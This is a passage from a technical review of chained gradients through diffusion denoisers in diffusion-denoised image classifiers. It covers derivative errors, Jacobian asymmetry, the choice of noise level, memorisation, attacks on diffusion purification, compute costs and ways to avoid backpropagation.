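### Small output errors can hide large derivative errors

Training penalises errors only in a denoiser's output, so its derivative can be inaccurate even when its output is accurate. Suppose a one-pixel denoiser differs from the ideal one by 0.01 sin(100x̃). Its output is wrong by at most 0.01, but its derivative is wrong by up to 1. For comparison, a denoiser that leaves its input unchanged has a derivative of 1.

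*Estimating High Order Gradients of the Data Distribution by Denoising* measured this problem on synthetic data with known derivatives. For a 100-dimensional Gaussian, differentiating a trained score network gave a mean squared error of 43.8 in the second derivatives of the log-density. Reducing the randomness in the training loss lowered the error to 9.4, and training a network to output the second derivatives lowered it to 1.8. The denoiser's Jacobian contains these second derivatives multiplied by σ², so the same error matters less at low noise. A typical error of 6.6 (the square root of 43.8) becomes 0.07 in the Jacobian at σ = 0.1 and 0.0007 at σ = 0.01.

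*Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* (2026) reports a similar gap between SDXL, a large text-to-image model, and SDXL-Lightning, a faster version trained to imitate it in four steps. The relative difference was 0.75 for their outputs and 25 for their derivatives with respect to the text prompt. A few prompts caused most of the derivative difference. Without them it was 3.3, still four times the output difference. This is only indirect evidence about denoisers, because the derivatives were not taken with respect to the pixels and the outputs already differed considerably.

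Yakovlev, Markovich and Puchkin (2025) proved in *Implicit score matching meets denoising score matching* that a small error in the score does limit the error in its derivative if the score error is smooth enough. If the score error has typical size ε and bounded derivatives of order k, then for small ε the typical derivative error is at most proportional to ε^(1 − 1/k). The ripple above has a large derivative error only because its second derivative reaches 100.

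As the training set grows, the errors in the score and in its derivative shrink at the same rate, provided the networks are suitably smooth. Yakovlev and colleagues acknowledge that such smoothness is hard to enforce in practice. As far as they know, existing training methods control only the first derivative, but their theorem needs bounds on higher derivatives. The guarantee also weakens as the noise level falls.

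### Backpropagation through an asymmetric Jacobian

An ideal denoiser has a symmetric Jacobian, but an ordinary network is not constrained to have one. Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *On Investigating the Conservative Property of Score-Based Generative Models*, explain that a score network's Jacobian is symmetric everywhere only if the network's output is the gradient of some scalar-valued function, such as a log-density. Most score networks output a vector directly, so their approximation errors usually make the Jacobian asymmetric.

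The score's Jacobian is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, which changes sign when transposed. The normalised asymmetry is the antisymmetric part's share of the Jacobian's squared size. Chao and colleagues measured it for an ordinary score network and for one trained with an extra penalty on asymmetry.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.19% | 0.08% |
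| CIFAR-100 | 0.23% | 0.14% |
| ImageNet, 32 by 32 pixels | 0.07% | 0.05% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.07% | 0.05% |

The denoiser's Jacobian, J, may be much less symmetric than these small shares suggest. The score's Jacobian is (J − I)/σ², and most of its size comes from the identity matrix I, which is symmetric and cancels when one computes J. The singular values that Sastry and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10 imply that J − I has roughly 30 times the squared size of J. A normalised asymmetry of 0.19% in the score's Jacobian would then be about 6% in the denoiser's, making the antisymmetric part about a quarter as large as J. This estimate is rough because it combines measurements from different experiments, possibly at different noise levels.

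The asymmetry matters because backpropagation multiplies by Jᵀ. In the earlier example, where clean images form a thin strip, suppose the trained denoiser's only error is that moving the noisy point by 1 along the strip also moves the denoised point by 0.1 across it. The classifier's gradient is (1, 10), so it responds strongly to movement across the strip. The error therefore changes the chained gradient from (0.94, 0.38) to (1.94, 0.38). This roughly doubles the component along the strip and makes the gradient look more natural, but the increase comes from the classifier's sensitivity to unnatural changes. Multiplying by J instead would give (0.94, 0.48).

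A network that computes a single number and returns its gradient is guaranteed to have a symmetric Jacobian, but Chao and colleagues found that this design made the model worse. With a deterministic sampler on CIFAR-10, the symmetric network had an FID of 16.7, compared with 7.5 for the ordinary network and 7.2 for the one trained with the asymmetry penalty. On three two-dimensional datasets, *Matrix-Free Least Squares Solvers* (2025) reduced the normalised asymmetry to between an eighth and a quarter of what the penalty achieved, but did not reduce the error in the score, so a symmetric Jacobian can still be wrong.

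### Conditioning at low and high noise

In *DreamFusion*, Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022) used an image diffusion model to create three-dimensional objects from text. They adjusted each object until pictures of it from random angles were plausible under the diffusion model. The full gradient includes the derivative of the noise predictor, but they left it out because they found that it took a lot of computation and was poorly conditioned at low noise. This derivative is a matrix, and a poorly conditioned matrix scales some directions far more than others.

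That finding does not carry over directly to the chained gradient, which uses the derivative of the denoiser. If n(x̃) is the predicted noise, scaled to standard deviation 1, then D(x̃) = x̃ − σ n(x̃), and

J = I − σ ∂n/∂x̃

The two derivatives are poorly conditioned at opposite ends of the noise range. The table gives the ratio of the larger eigenvalue to the smaller one for an ideal model of the strip.

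| σ | Noise predictor | Denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 396 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 24 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 10 | 1.04 | 385 |

At low noise, the noise predictor responds to movement across the strip but barely to movement along it, whereas the denoiser leaves both almost unchanged. A high ratio between the denoiser's responses in the two directions is useful because it removes the noisy component of the classifier's gradient.

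But the suppression depends on subtracting nearly equal numbers. At σ = 0.5, the eigenvalue across the strip is 1 − 0.962 = 0.038. If the trained noise predictor's derivative is 5% too small in this direction, the eigenvalue becomes 0.087, and more than twice as much static gets through. If it is 5% too large, the eigenvalue becomes −0.010, and the component across the strip changes sign, which can never happen with an ideal denoiser. These errors matter more when the classifier is steeper in unnatural directions.

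### Choosing the noise level

Adding more noise makes the chained gradient look more natural but ties it less closely to the input. In their examples of denoised training images, Sastry and colleagues found that images denoised from timesteps below 350 stayed close to the input, while those from timesteps above 700 were much further away and often no longer showed the original class. They made their gradient pictures at timestep 300, where denoised images stay close to the input.

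The one-pixel example, with clean images −1 and +1, shows why no setting is ideal. Suppose the clean image is +1. The second column below gives the share of noise draws whose denoised value is closer to +1 than to −1, and the third gives the Jacobian at a noisy value of 1.

| σ | Denoised towards the right image | Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | nearly 0 |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 0.005 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 0.42 |
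| 2 | 69.1% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 59.9% | 0.06 |

At σ = 0.5 the denoiser almost always recovers the right image, but it puts so much of the weight on one of the two images that almost none of the classifier's gradient gets through. At σ = 1 much more of the gradient gets through, but about one draw in six leads towards the wrong image. Above σ = 1, both columns get worse.

Photographs have many kinds of uncertainty, so some of the gradient can remain at a low noise level. The exact outline of an ear may still be uncertain when the animal is clearly a dog. *Estimating High Order Gradients of the Data Distribution by Denoising* found larger posterior variances near edges than in backgrounds. For handwritten digits at σ = 0.5, the main patterns of variation included different digits, with both a 7 and a 9 appearing for a noisy 7. A gradient picture can therefore show uncertain details at one noise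 level and alternative classes at another. Displaying the denoised image next to the gradient would show whether the image still depicts the same object, and repeating the picture at several noise levels would show which features depend on the noise level.

### Memorised images

If a training set contains many copies of a photograph, the diffusion model may memorise it. The posterior covariance then shrinks towards zero, and the chained gradient should shrink with it. The covariance identity still holds, but for a distribution of clean images in which that photograph is far too common.

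Mahajan and colleagues tested this by training a diffusion transformer on 70,000 face photographs. They pasted a watermark at a random position in 10% of the photographs and added 100 copies each of 20 others. They then computed full Jacobians and summed each row. A row sum gives the change in one denoised value when every noisy value in the same colour channel rises by the same small amount. It is close to 1 if the denoiser passes on uniform changes in brightness, and close to 0 if the output is fixed. The table gives median row sums for this model and for Stable Diffusion, which had memorised some of its training images without anyone deliberately planting watermarks or copies.

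| Content | Face model | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Images with nothing memorised | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Outside the memorised region | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Inside the memorised region | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Whole image memorised | 0.45 | 0.54–0.58 |

The collapse is clear but far from complete. Row sums also have a direct meaning for the chained gradient g. For a single-channel image, if r_j is the sum of row j and u is the denoised image, then

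Σ_i g_i = Σ_j r_j ∂ℓ/∂u_j

Even if the Jacobian is asymmetric, the entries of the chained gradient add up to a weighted sum of the entries of the classifier's own gradient, with the Jacobian's row sums as weights. A memorised region therefore contributes about half as much to this sum as it would if it weren't memorised. The measurements behind this estimate come from compressed representations of images that the models generated, so the reduction may differ for noisy photographs in a pixel-based pipeline.

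A low row sum can have causes other than memorisation. Mahajan and colleagues also found low values in plain studio backgrounds, which the denoiser predicts confidently. Row sums also depend on the noise level. They all fall at high noise and approach 1 at very low noise. At the last step of sampling, their map of memorised regions in Stable Diffusion was no better than marking the entire image. A weak chained gradient in one part of a picture can therefore result from memorisation, a predictable background, the choice of noise level or the classifier's low sensitivity to that part.

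### Unfamiliar inputs

An ideal denoiser treats every noisy image as a noisy version of something from its training distribution. In the one-pixel example at σ = 1, a noisy value of 3 gives a denoised value of 0.995 and a Jacobian of 0.01. If the clean input was actually 3, the denoiser has replaced it with a value close to +1, and the small Jacobian implies a certainty unrelated to that input.

A trained denoiser is even less predictable, because its training loss and Yakovlev and colleagues' guarantee both average the error over noisy training images, so neither limits the error at an input that almost never occurs in training. *Score Jacobian Chaining* (2022) found a related problem when applying a denoiser to images rendered from three-dimensional models. Its method adds noise to each image before denoising, as diffusion-denoised classifiers also do. The added noise matches the kind used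 in training, but it doesn't make the image's content more like the training images.

Sastry and colleagues averaged classifiers' predictions over denoised images from timesteps up to 450, and tested them on ImageNet photographs with severe artificial corruptions such as blur. For an ordinary ResNet-50, denoising raised accuracy on corrupted images from 17.9% to 27.1% but lowered it on clean ones from 76.2% to 71.4%. For a stronger vision transformer, it lowered accuracy on both, from 50.8% to 48.3% on corrupted images and from 83.7% to 80.4% on clean ones. So moving an unfamiliar image towards the training data can help a weak classifier while removing information that a stronger one could have used. These accuracies do not measure gradient error, but a gradient evaluated at the denoised image may describe features that denoising added.

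### Readable gradients and robust classifiers

Sastry and colleagues regard their pictures as further evidence that robustness and perceptually aligned gradients occur together. That may well be so, but neither guarantees the other. A gradient picture shows only a direction, while robustness depends on how far the image is from a different label. Suppose a two-class linear classifier's log-odds are 0.5 at an image and have a gradient of length 1. An attacker must move the image by 0.5 to change its label. Subtracting 0.45 from the log-odds everywhere reduces that distance to 0.05 without changing the gradient.

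The smoothing certificate doesn't provide a link either, because it covers only the majority vote, not single draws or their gradients. If each draw is wrong with probability 0.1, at least one of ten draws is wrong 65% of the time, but a wrong label wins a majority less than 0.02% of the time.

Research on diffusion purification shows that a defence can seem far more robust than it is. Purification adds noise to an image, then removes it in many steps before classification. Xiao and colleagues, among others, defend the method by arguing that an ideal diffusion model is extremely unlikely to return an unnatural image. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) reply in *DiffBreak* that this argument assumes the score model is accurate even on inputs chosen by an attacker. They prove that backpropagating the classifier's loss through purification optimises the entire denoising process, and conclude that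 such attacks act mainly on the score model rather than the classifier.

The attacker changes the score model's output by changing its input. The weights stay fixed, although their theorem describes the attack as changing them. The gradient also contains the classifier's slope, so the classifier is still part of the explanation. The result is best read as a warning that a denoiser is itself a network with errors, which an attacker can find using gradients.

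Kassis and colleagues also found mistakes in how earlier studies computed gradients. Some studies used too few noise draws, some recomputed intermediate steps at slightly different times from the original pass, and others left out paths by which the input affects the output. A wrong gradient weakens the attack, which makes the defence look stronger. When they corrected the gradients and tested a single purification, accuracy under attack fell from an earlier figure of 62.1% to 48.1% for the well-known method DiffPure, and from 24.5% to 19.5% for GDMP.

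Stricter tests gave lower accuracy. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that change each pixel value by up to 8/255. In the first two columns of figures, an image counts as correct only if all ten of its purifications give the right label.

| Method | All ten right, earlier study | All ten right, corrected | Majority of ten, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 36.9% | 17.2% | 39.5% |
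| GDMP | 31.1% | 7.0% | 16.8% |

The earlier study used a different standard attack, so the corrected gradients may not account for the whole drop. The largest change was for MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Its reported accuracy of 92.7% fell to 25.8%, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications. Kassis and colleagues attribute the earlier figure to missing derivatives. They also tested attacks limited by visual similarity instead of the size of each pixel change, and these reduced accuracy to 3.1% or less for every majority vote they tried.

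No attack can overturn a valid smoothing certificate within its radius, however accurate the attack's gradients. DiffBreak does not dispute this, but it leaves certified versions out of its tests, arguing that they need thousands of samples per image and that changes beyond the radius can still be invisible. For example, changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74, well outside the radii of 0.5 and 1.0 at which researchers usually report certified accuracy. Kassis and colleagues also find that voting gives uncertified purification partial but meaningful protection against attacks with limited pixel changes. They still consider purification promising because it preserves accuracy on clean images better than earlier purification methods.

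## What do the gradients cost, and can the denoiser's derivative be skipped?

For each noise draw, a chained gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through both the denoiser and the classifier. A noise-trained or adversarially trained classifier needs these passes through only one network. In the ImageNet system of Carlini and colleagues, the denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier has 305 million, so the chained gradient passes through 2.8 times as many parameters as a gradient through the classifier alone.

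Parameter counts are only a rough guide to computation. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compares several recent image generators. JiT-H/16, which works directly on pixels, has 953 million parameters and needs 182 billion arithmetic operations per pass. PixelFlow has 677 million parameters but needs 2,909 billion operations to run all its stages.

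### Time per gradient

Carlini and colleagues report that prediction alone takes 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 GPU with a batch size of 32. This is probably the time for the whole batch, or about 0.047 seconds per image, because Sastry and colleagues used the same diffusion model on a slower GPU and took 0.5 seconds to denoise and classify nine noisy copies of an image, or about 0.056 seconds per copy. The difference matters for certification, where 10,000 draws would take about eight minutes at 0.047 seconds each but more than four hours at 1.5 seconds each.

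Neither paper reports how long the backward pass takes. Because the weights are frozen and need no gradients, the backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The two together should therefore take at least 0.1 seconds per draw in this system.

The true figure may be higher. Wallace, Gokul and colleagues report in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* that Stable Diffusion took 6 seconds to generate an image in 50 steps, and 33 seconds when a gradient through the one-step clean estimate guided every step. Part of the increase comes from the guiding network and from the decoder, which turns Stable Diffusion's compressed representation into pixels. If guidance slowed the ImageNet system by the same factor of 5.5, each draw would take about 0.26 seconds, and averaging over 20 draws would take about five seconds.

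### Why the full Jacobian is unnecessary

The chain rule writes the denoiser Jacobian as a product of the derivatives of its layers, J = J_n ⋯ J_1. Backpropagation starts with the classifier's gradient v at the denoised image and multiplies it by one transposed layer derivative at a time:

Jᵀv = J_1ᵀ( ⋯ (J_nᵀ v))

Every intermediate result is a vector, so the computation never forms the full matrix J. Computing all of J would take one backward pass for each value in the denoised image. A CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072 passes, few enough that Sastry and colleagues could compute J for a few examples. A 224-by-224 colour image would need 150,528 passes, or about two hours at 0.05 seconds each, and the matrix would take up 91 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

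### Memory

Memory can be a tighter limit than time. Backpropagation needs the activations (the layers' intermediate outputs) from the forward pass, and a chained gradient needs them for both networks. Vaeth and colleagues say this "dramatically increases memory cost". *Dreamguider* (2024) argues that this memory requirement limits the use of classifier guidance because diffusion models that produce photorealistic images are often very large.

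Gradient checkpointing saves memory by storing only some activations and recomputing the rest. If a network has 100 layers of equal size, divided into ten blocks of ten, the forward pass stores only the input to each block. The backward pass reruns one block at a time, so it needs about 20 sets of activations at once instead of 100. Each block runs forward twice, which raises the total work from two passes to three.

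Averaging over more draws does not have to use more memory, because one can process the draws one at a time and keep only the running sum of their gradients.

### Paying for training or for each gradient

The chained gradient does not require training a special classifier. *One step further with Monte-Carlo sampler to guide diffusion better* (2026) describes the tradeoff for guidance in general. The method needs no retraining and no classifier that takes the noise level as input, but it backpropagates at every step. Vaeth and colleagues point out that a noise-trained guidance classifier needs retraining whenever the labels or the diffusion model's noise process change.

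In adversarial training, an attack with seven gradient steps adds seven forward and backward passes to the usual one, so each update takes up to eight times as much computation as in ordinary training. Once the classifier is trained, each input gradient takes no more computation than an ordinary classifier's.

Sastry and colleagues needed up to three days to finetune their ImageNet guidance classifier. If a noise-trained classifier took as long to train on one processor and saved 0.1 to 0.26 seconds per gradient, the time saved would exceed the training time after roughly one to three million gradients. Making a few hundred gradient pictures requires far fewer than that, but guiding 50,000 images through 25 steps each takes 1.25 million, which is within that range.

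This calculation assumes that a suitable diffusion model already exists. Vaeth and colleagues trained theirs, for 64-by-64-pixel faces, in about three days on one processor. The alternative, an adversarially trained classifier, also requires no training if a suitable one already exists.

### Treating the Jacobian as the identity

The simplest shortcut is to leave out the denoiser's Jacobian J and use the classifier's gradient v at the denoised image as if it were the gradient at the noisy image. This is equivalent to treating the predicted noise n(x̃) in D(x̃) = x̃ − σ n(x̃) as a constant, which makes the derivative of D the identity matrix. The denoiser still runs forward once, but needs no backward pass or stored activations.

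Several guidance methods avoid differentiating through the denoiser. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) distinguishes guidance in data space, which corrects the clean estimate directly, from guidance in noise space, which backpropagates through the denoiser. Shen and colleagues describe one data-space method, Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion, which differentiates the loss with respect to the clean estimate and multiplies the result by a constant that depends on the timestep.

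*Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (2023) combines both kinds. Its "forward" guidance uses the chained gradient. Its "backward" guidance finds a change to the clean estimate that minimises the loss, then transfers it to the noisy image. Each backward step takes less compute, so the method can run several. The paper added backward guidance because forward guidance sometimes produced realistic images that didn't match the prompt well. This fits the role of J, which weakens changes that are unlikely under the diffusion model, including some that would reduce the loss.

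Under suitable assumptions, skipping the denoiser's Jacobian J doesn't change the result. *CFG++* (2024) describes decomposed diffusion sampling, which avoids the Jacobian by making further assumptions about the data manifold. For example, if J is an exact projection onto the manifold's tangent directions and the correction already lies along them, applying J leaves it unchanged. But an ordinary classifier's gradient lies largely off the manifold, so this assumption fails for classifiers, and J matters most in this case because it would remove the off-manifold part.

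### Why DreamFusion is a different case

DreamFusion is the best-known success of leaving out a diffusion model's derivative. Poole and colleagues first tried adjusting an image to minimise the diffusion model's training loss, the squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise actually added. The gradient of this loss is that difference multiplied by the derivatives of the noise predictor and the image generator. This gradient gave unrealistic results even when they optimised the pixels directly. Leaving out the noise predictor's derivative gave a gradient that worked.

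*DreamFusion* leaves out the diffusion model's derivative and proves that the result is the exact gradient of another loss, which measures how far noisy versions of the generated image are from the diffusion model's distribution. *Score Jacobian Chaining* reaches a similar method by treating the score as the gradient to pass back through the image generator, so the diffusion model's derivative never appears.

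DreamFusion's reason for omitting J does not apply to the chained gradient. In DreamFusion, the diffusion model supplies the direction in which to change the image. A diffusion-denoised classifier gets that direction from the classifier, whose gradient has to pass through the denoiser to reach the pixels, so leaving out J gives the wrong gradient for the pipeline.

### A wrong gradient can still guide

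The shortcut can work in guidance because the next denoising pass applies J anyway. Moving the noisy image by ηv, where η is small, moves the denoised image by about ηJv. With an ideal denoiser, the chained gradient would move the noisy image by ηJv instead, which moves the denoised image by about ηJ²v.

In the earlier strip example at σ = 0.5, the classifier's gradient is v = (1, 10), where the second component points off the strip. The denoised image moves along (0.94, 0.38) with the shortcut and (0.89, 0.015) with the chained gradient, so both remove most of the unnatural change.

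The shortcut also raises the pipeline's log-probability if the step is small and the denoiser is ideal. The rise is ηvᵀJv, which cannot be negative because J has no negative eigenvalues. However, the shortcut is less efficient than the chained gradient. In the strip example, with steps of equal length, the log-probability rises at a rate of 0.48 with the shortcut and 1.02 with the chained gradient.

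When the gradient itself is shown as a picture, no later denoising pass removes the static. Sastry and colleagues show the gradient before multiplication by J, which is what the shortcut would display, and it does not resemble the object. This remains the most direct comparison of the gradient with and without J. Ma and colleagues' ImageNet guidance, described earlier, also leaves out J, but they did not run it with J as well. A fair test would use the same classifier, denoiser and noise draws for both gradients and scale them to the same length, since J also shrinks the gradient.

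### Other ways to avoid backpropagation

An ideal Jacobian is symmetric, so Jv equals Jᵀv, and two forward passes are enough to estimate it:

Jv ≈ [D(x̃ + hv) − D(x̃)] / h, for a small number h

This keeps the denoiser's filtering without storing its activations. A trained denoiser's Jacobian is not exactly symmetric, so the result can differ considerably from the pipeline's true gradient, as in the previous section's example.

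Another option is to train a separate network to estimate the posterior covariance, as *On the Guidance of Flow Matching* proposes. The covariance depends only on the distribution of images, so the same network would work with any classifier.

A third method needs no derivatives. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) derives it for a classifier built from a diffusion model's training loss, but does not use it in experiments. Applied to a diffusion-denoised classifier, the method averages the noise draws, each weighted by the log-probability it produces, and divides by σ². This is the formula from the first step of the smoothness proof in the section on noise-trained classifiers. The formula is exact, but the average converges very slowly. If the log-probability ℓ is replaced with a function that is always 1 or −1, the estimate from one draw for a 224-by-224 colour image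 has a length of about 388/σ, while the bound from that proof limits the true gradient to 0.8/σ. It would take more than 230,000 draws to reduce the random error to the length of the gradient. With the 10,000 draws used for a certificate, the estimate would still be mostly noise.

### Through the whole sampling chain

Wallace and colleagues object to one-step gradients for a different reason. At high noise, the one-step estimate can look quite unlike the image the diffusion model finally generates, so a gradient computed from the estimate may improve the wrong image. They instead differentiate a loss on the final image with respect to the initial noise.

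Ordinary backpropagation through 50 steps would need nearly a terabyte of memory. Checkpointing could hold the memory constant, but would multiply the work of the backward pass by the number of steps. Wallace and colleagues avoid both costs with an invertible sampler called EDICT:

1. Keep two noisy images, x and y, which start out identical.
2. Update x by rescaling it and adding a multiple of the noise predicted from y. Then update y in the same way, using the new x.
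3. Mix the two images slightly to stop them drifting apart.
4. During the backward pass, undo these operations to recover each earlier pair.

Step 2 is reversible because it changes x but not y, so the predicted noise can be recomputed and subtracted. Memory no longer grows with the number of steps.

Each optimisation step takes 45 seconds, and an image typically needs 10 to 50 steps. Each image therefore takes 7.5 to 37.5 minutes, or 14 to 68 times as long as one-step guidance.

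Wallace and colleagues tested the method by using classifiers to steer Stable Diffusion towards bird species, dog breeds and aircraft types that it rarely generated correctly. The table shows the change in class-specific FID compared with unguided images, with negative values indicating improvement.

| Classes | One-step guidance | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | +6.1% | −3.2% |
| Dogs | +0.3% | −5.3% |
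| Aircraft | +13.7% | −0.4% |

Another test involved placing a particular dog from a photograph in a new setting. Most raters judged 14% of the whole-chain images successful, compared with 1% for one-step guidance and 2% for no guidance.

These results favour the whole-chain method as a whole, but its advantage may not come from a more accurate gradient. It also revised each image many times, averaged its loss over 16 crops and used momentum, while one-step guidance made a single pass. Shen and colleagues found that random augmentation alone can improve an ordinary classifier's gradient.

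The objection also does not apply to a diffusion-denoised classifier's own gradient. That system classifies the one-step estimate, so differentiating through the estimate gives the exact gradient of its prediction. Differentiating through the whole chain would give the gradient of a different system, one that classifies the final image.

### Newer denoisers and one-step generators

The covariance identity still holds for a newer diffusion model if its network estimates the average clean image. The network may output the noise, the clean image, or the velocity, which is the clean image minus the noise. For an ideal network, all three give the same denoised image and Jacobian.

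Networks trained to predict the noise, the velocity or the clean image differ because converting their output into a clean image rescales its errors. Lee and Lee show that the conversion multiplies an error in the predicted noise by (1 − t)/t, where t is the clean image's share of the noisy mixture. This factor equals the noise level σ, so it is harmful at high noise but not at the moderate levels common in diffusion-denoised classifiers. The conversion multiplies a velocity error by 1 − t and leaves a clean-image error unchanged.

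One experiment compared small networks that differed only in whether they output the clean data, the velocity or the noise. The clean data lay close to two crossing lines in a 512-dimensional space, and a classifier's gradient through the clean estimate guided the samples. With networks that output the clean data, 93.3% of samples ended near the lines, compared with 21.5% for velocity and 0.5% for noise. Predicting clean data works better because the size of the original errors grows with the few dimensions of the data instead of the many dimensions of the space. Models that predict clean data also save computation if they operate on pixels, since the gradient does not have to pass through a decoder.

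A consistency model jumps to the end of the deterministic sampler's path, so it outputs a single plausible image instead of the average a denoiser gives. *Consistency Model is an Effective Posterior Sample Approximation for Diffusion Inverse Solvers* (2024) treats this output as an approximate draw from the possible clean images. The consistency model's Jacobian is not the posterior covariance divided by σ², even if training is perfect.

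For Gaussian data with variance s in some direction, solving the deterministic sampler's equation gives a derivative of √(s/(s + σ²)) in that direction, the square root of the one-shot denoiser's eigenvalue. In the earlier strip example at σ = 0.5, the gradient component pointing off the strip shrinks by a factor of 5, compared with 26 for one-shot denoising. The classifier gradient (1, 10) becomes (0.97, 1.96), which is 64 degrees from the strip instead of 22.

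When the only clean values are −1 and +1, an ideal consistency model maps every positive noisy value to +1 and every negative one to −1, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump. At a noisy value of 0.5 with σ = 1, the one-shot denoiser's derivative is 0.79, so it passes on most of the classifier's gradient, while the consistency model passes on none. Sharper denoised images can therefore improve classification, as they did in *Consistency Purification*, while making the gradient less useful.

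Flow maps jump between any two noise levels on the same path. When they jump all the way to a clean image, they have the same Jacobian as consistency models. Flow maps that output the average velocity over a jump can be used to recover the covariance, because for a jump of zero length they output the ordinary velocity, which determines the average clean image.

One-step generators trained only to match the overall distribution of images give no such guarantee. They turn random noise into realistic images, but their training doesn't determine which image each noise pattern should produce or how the image should change when the noise does.
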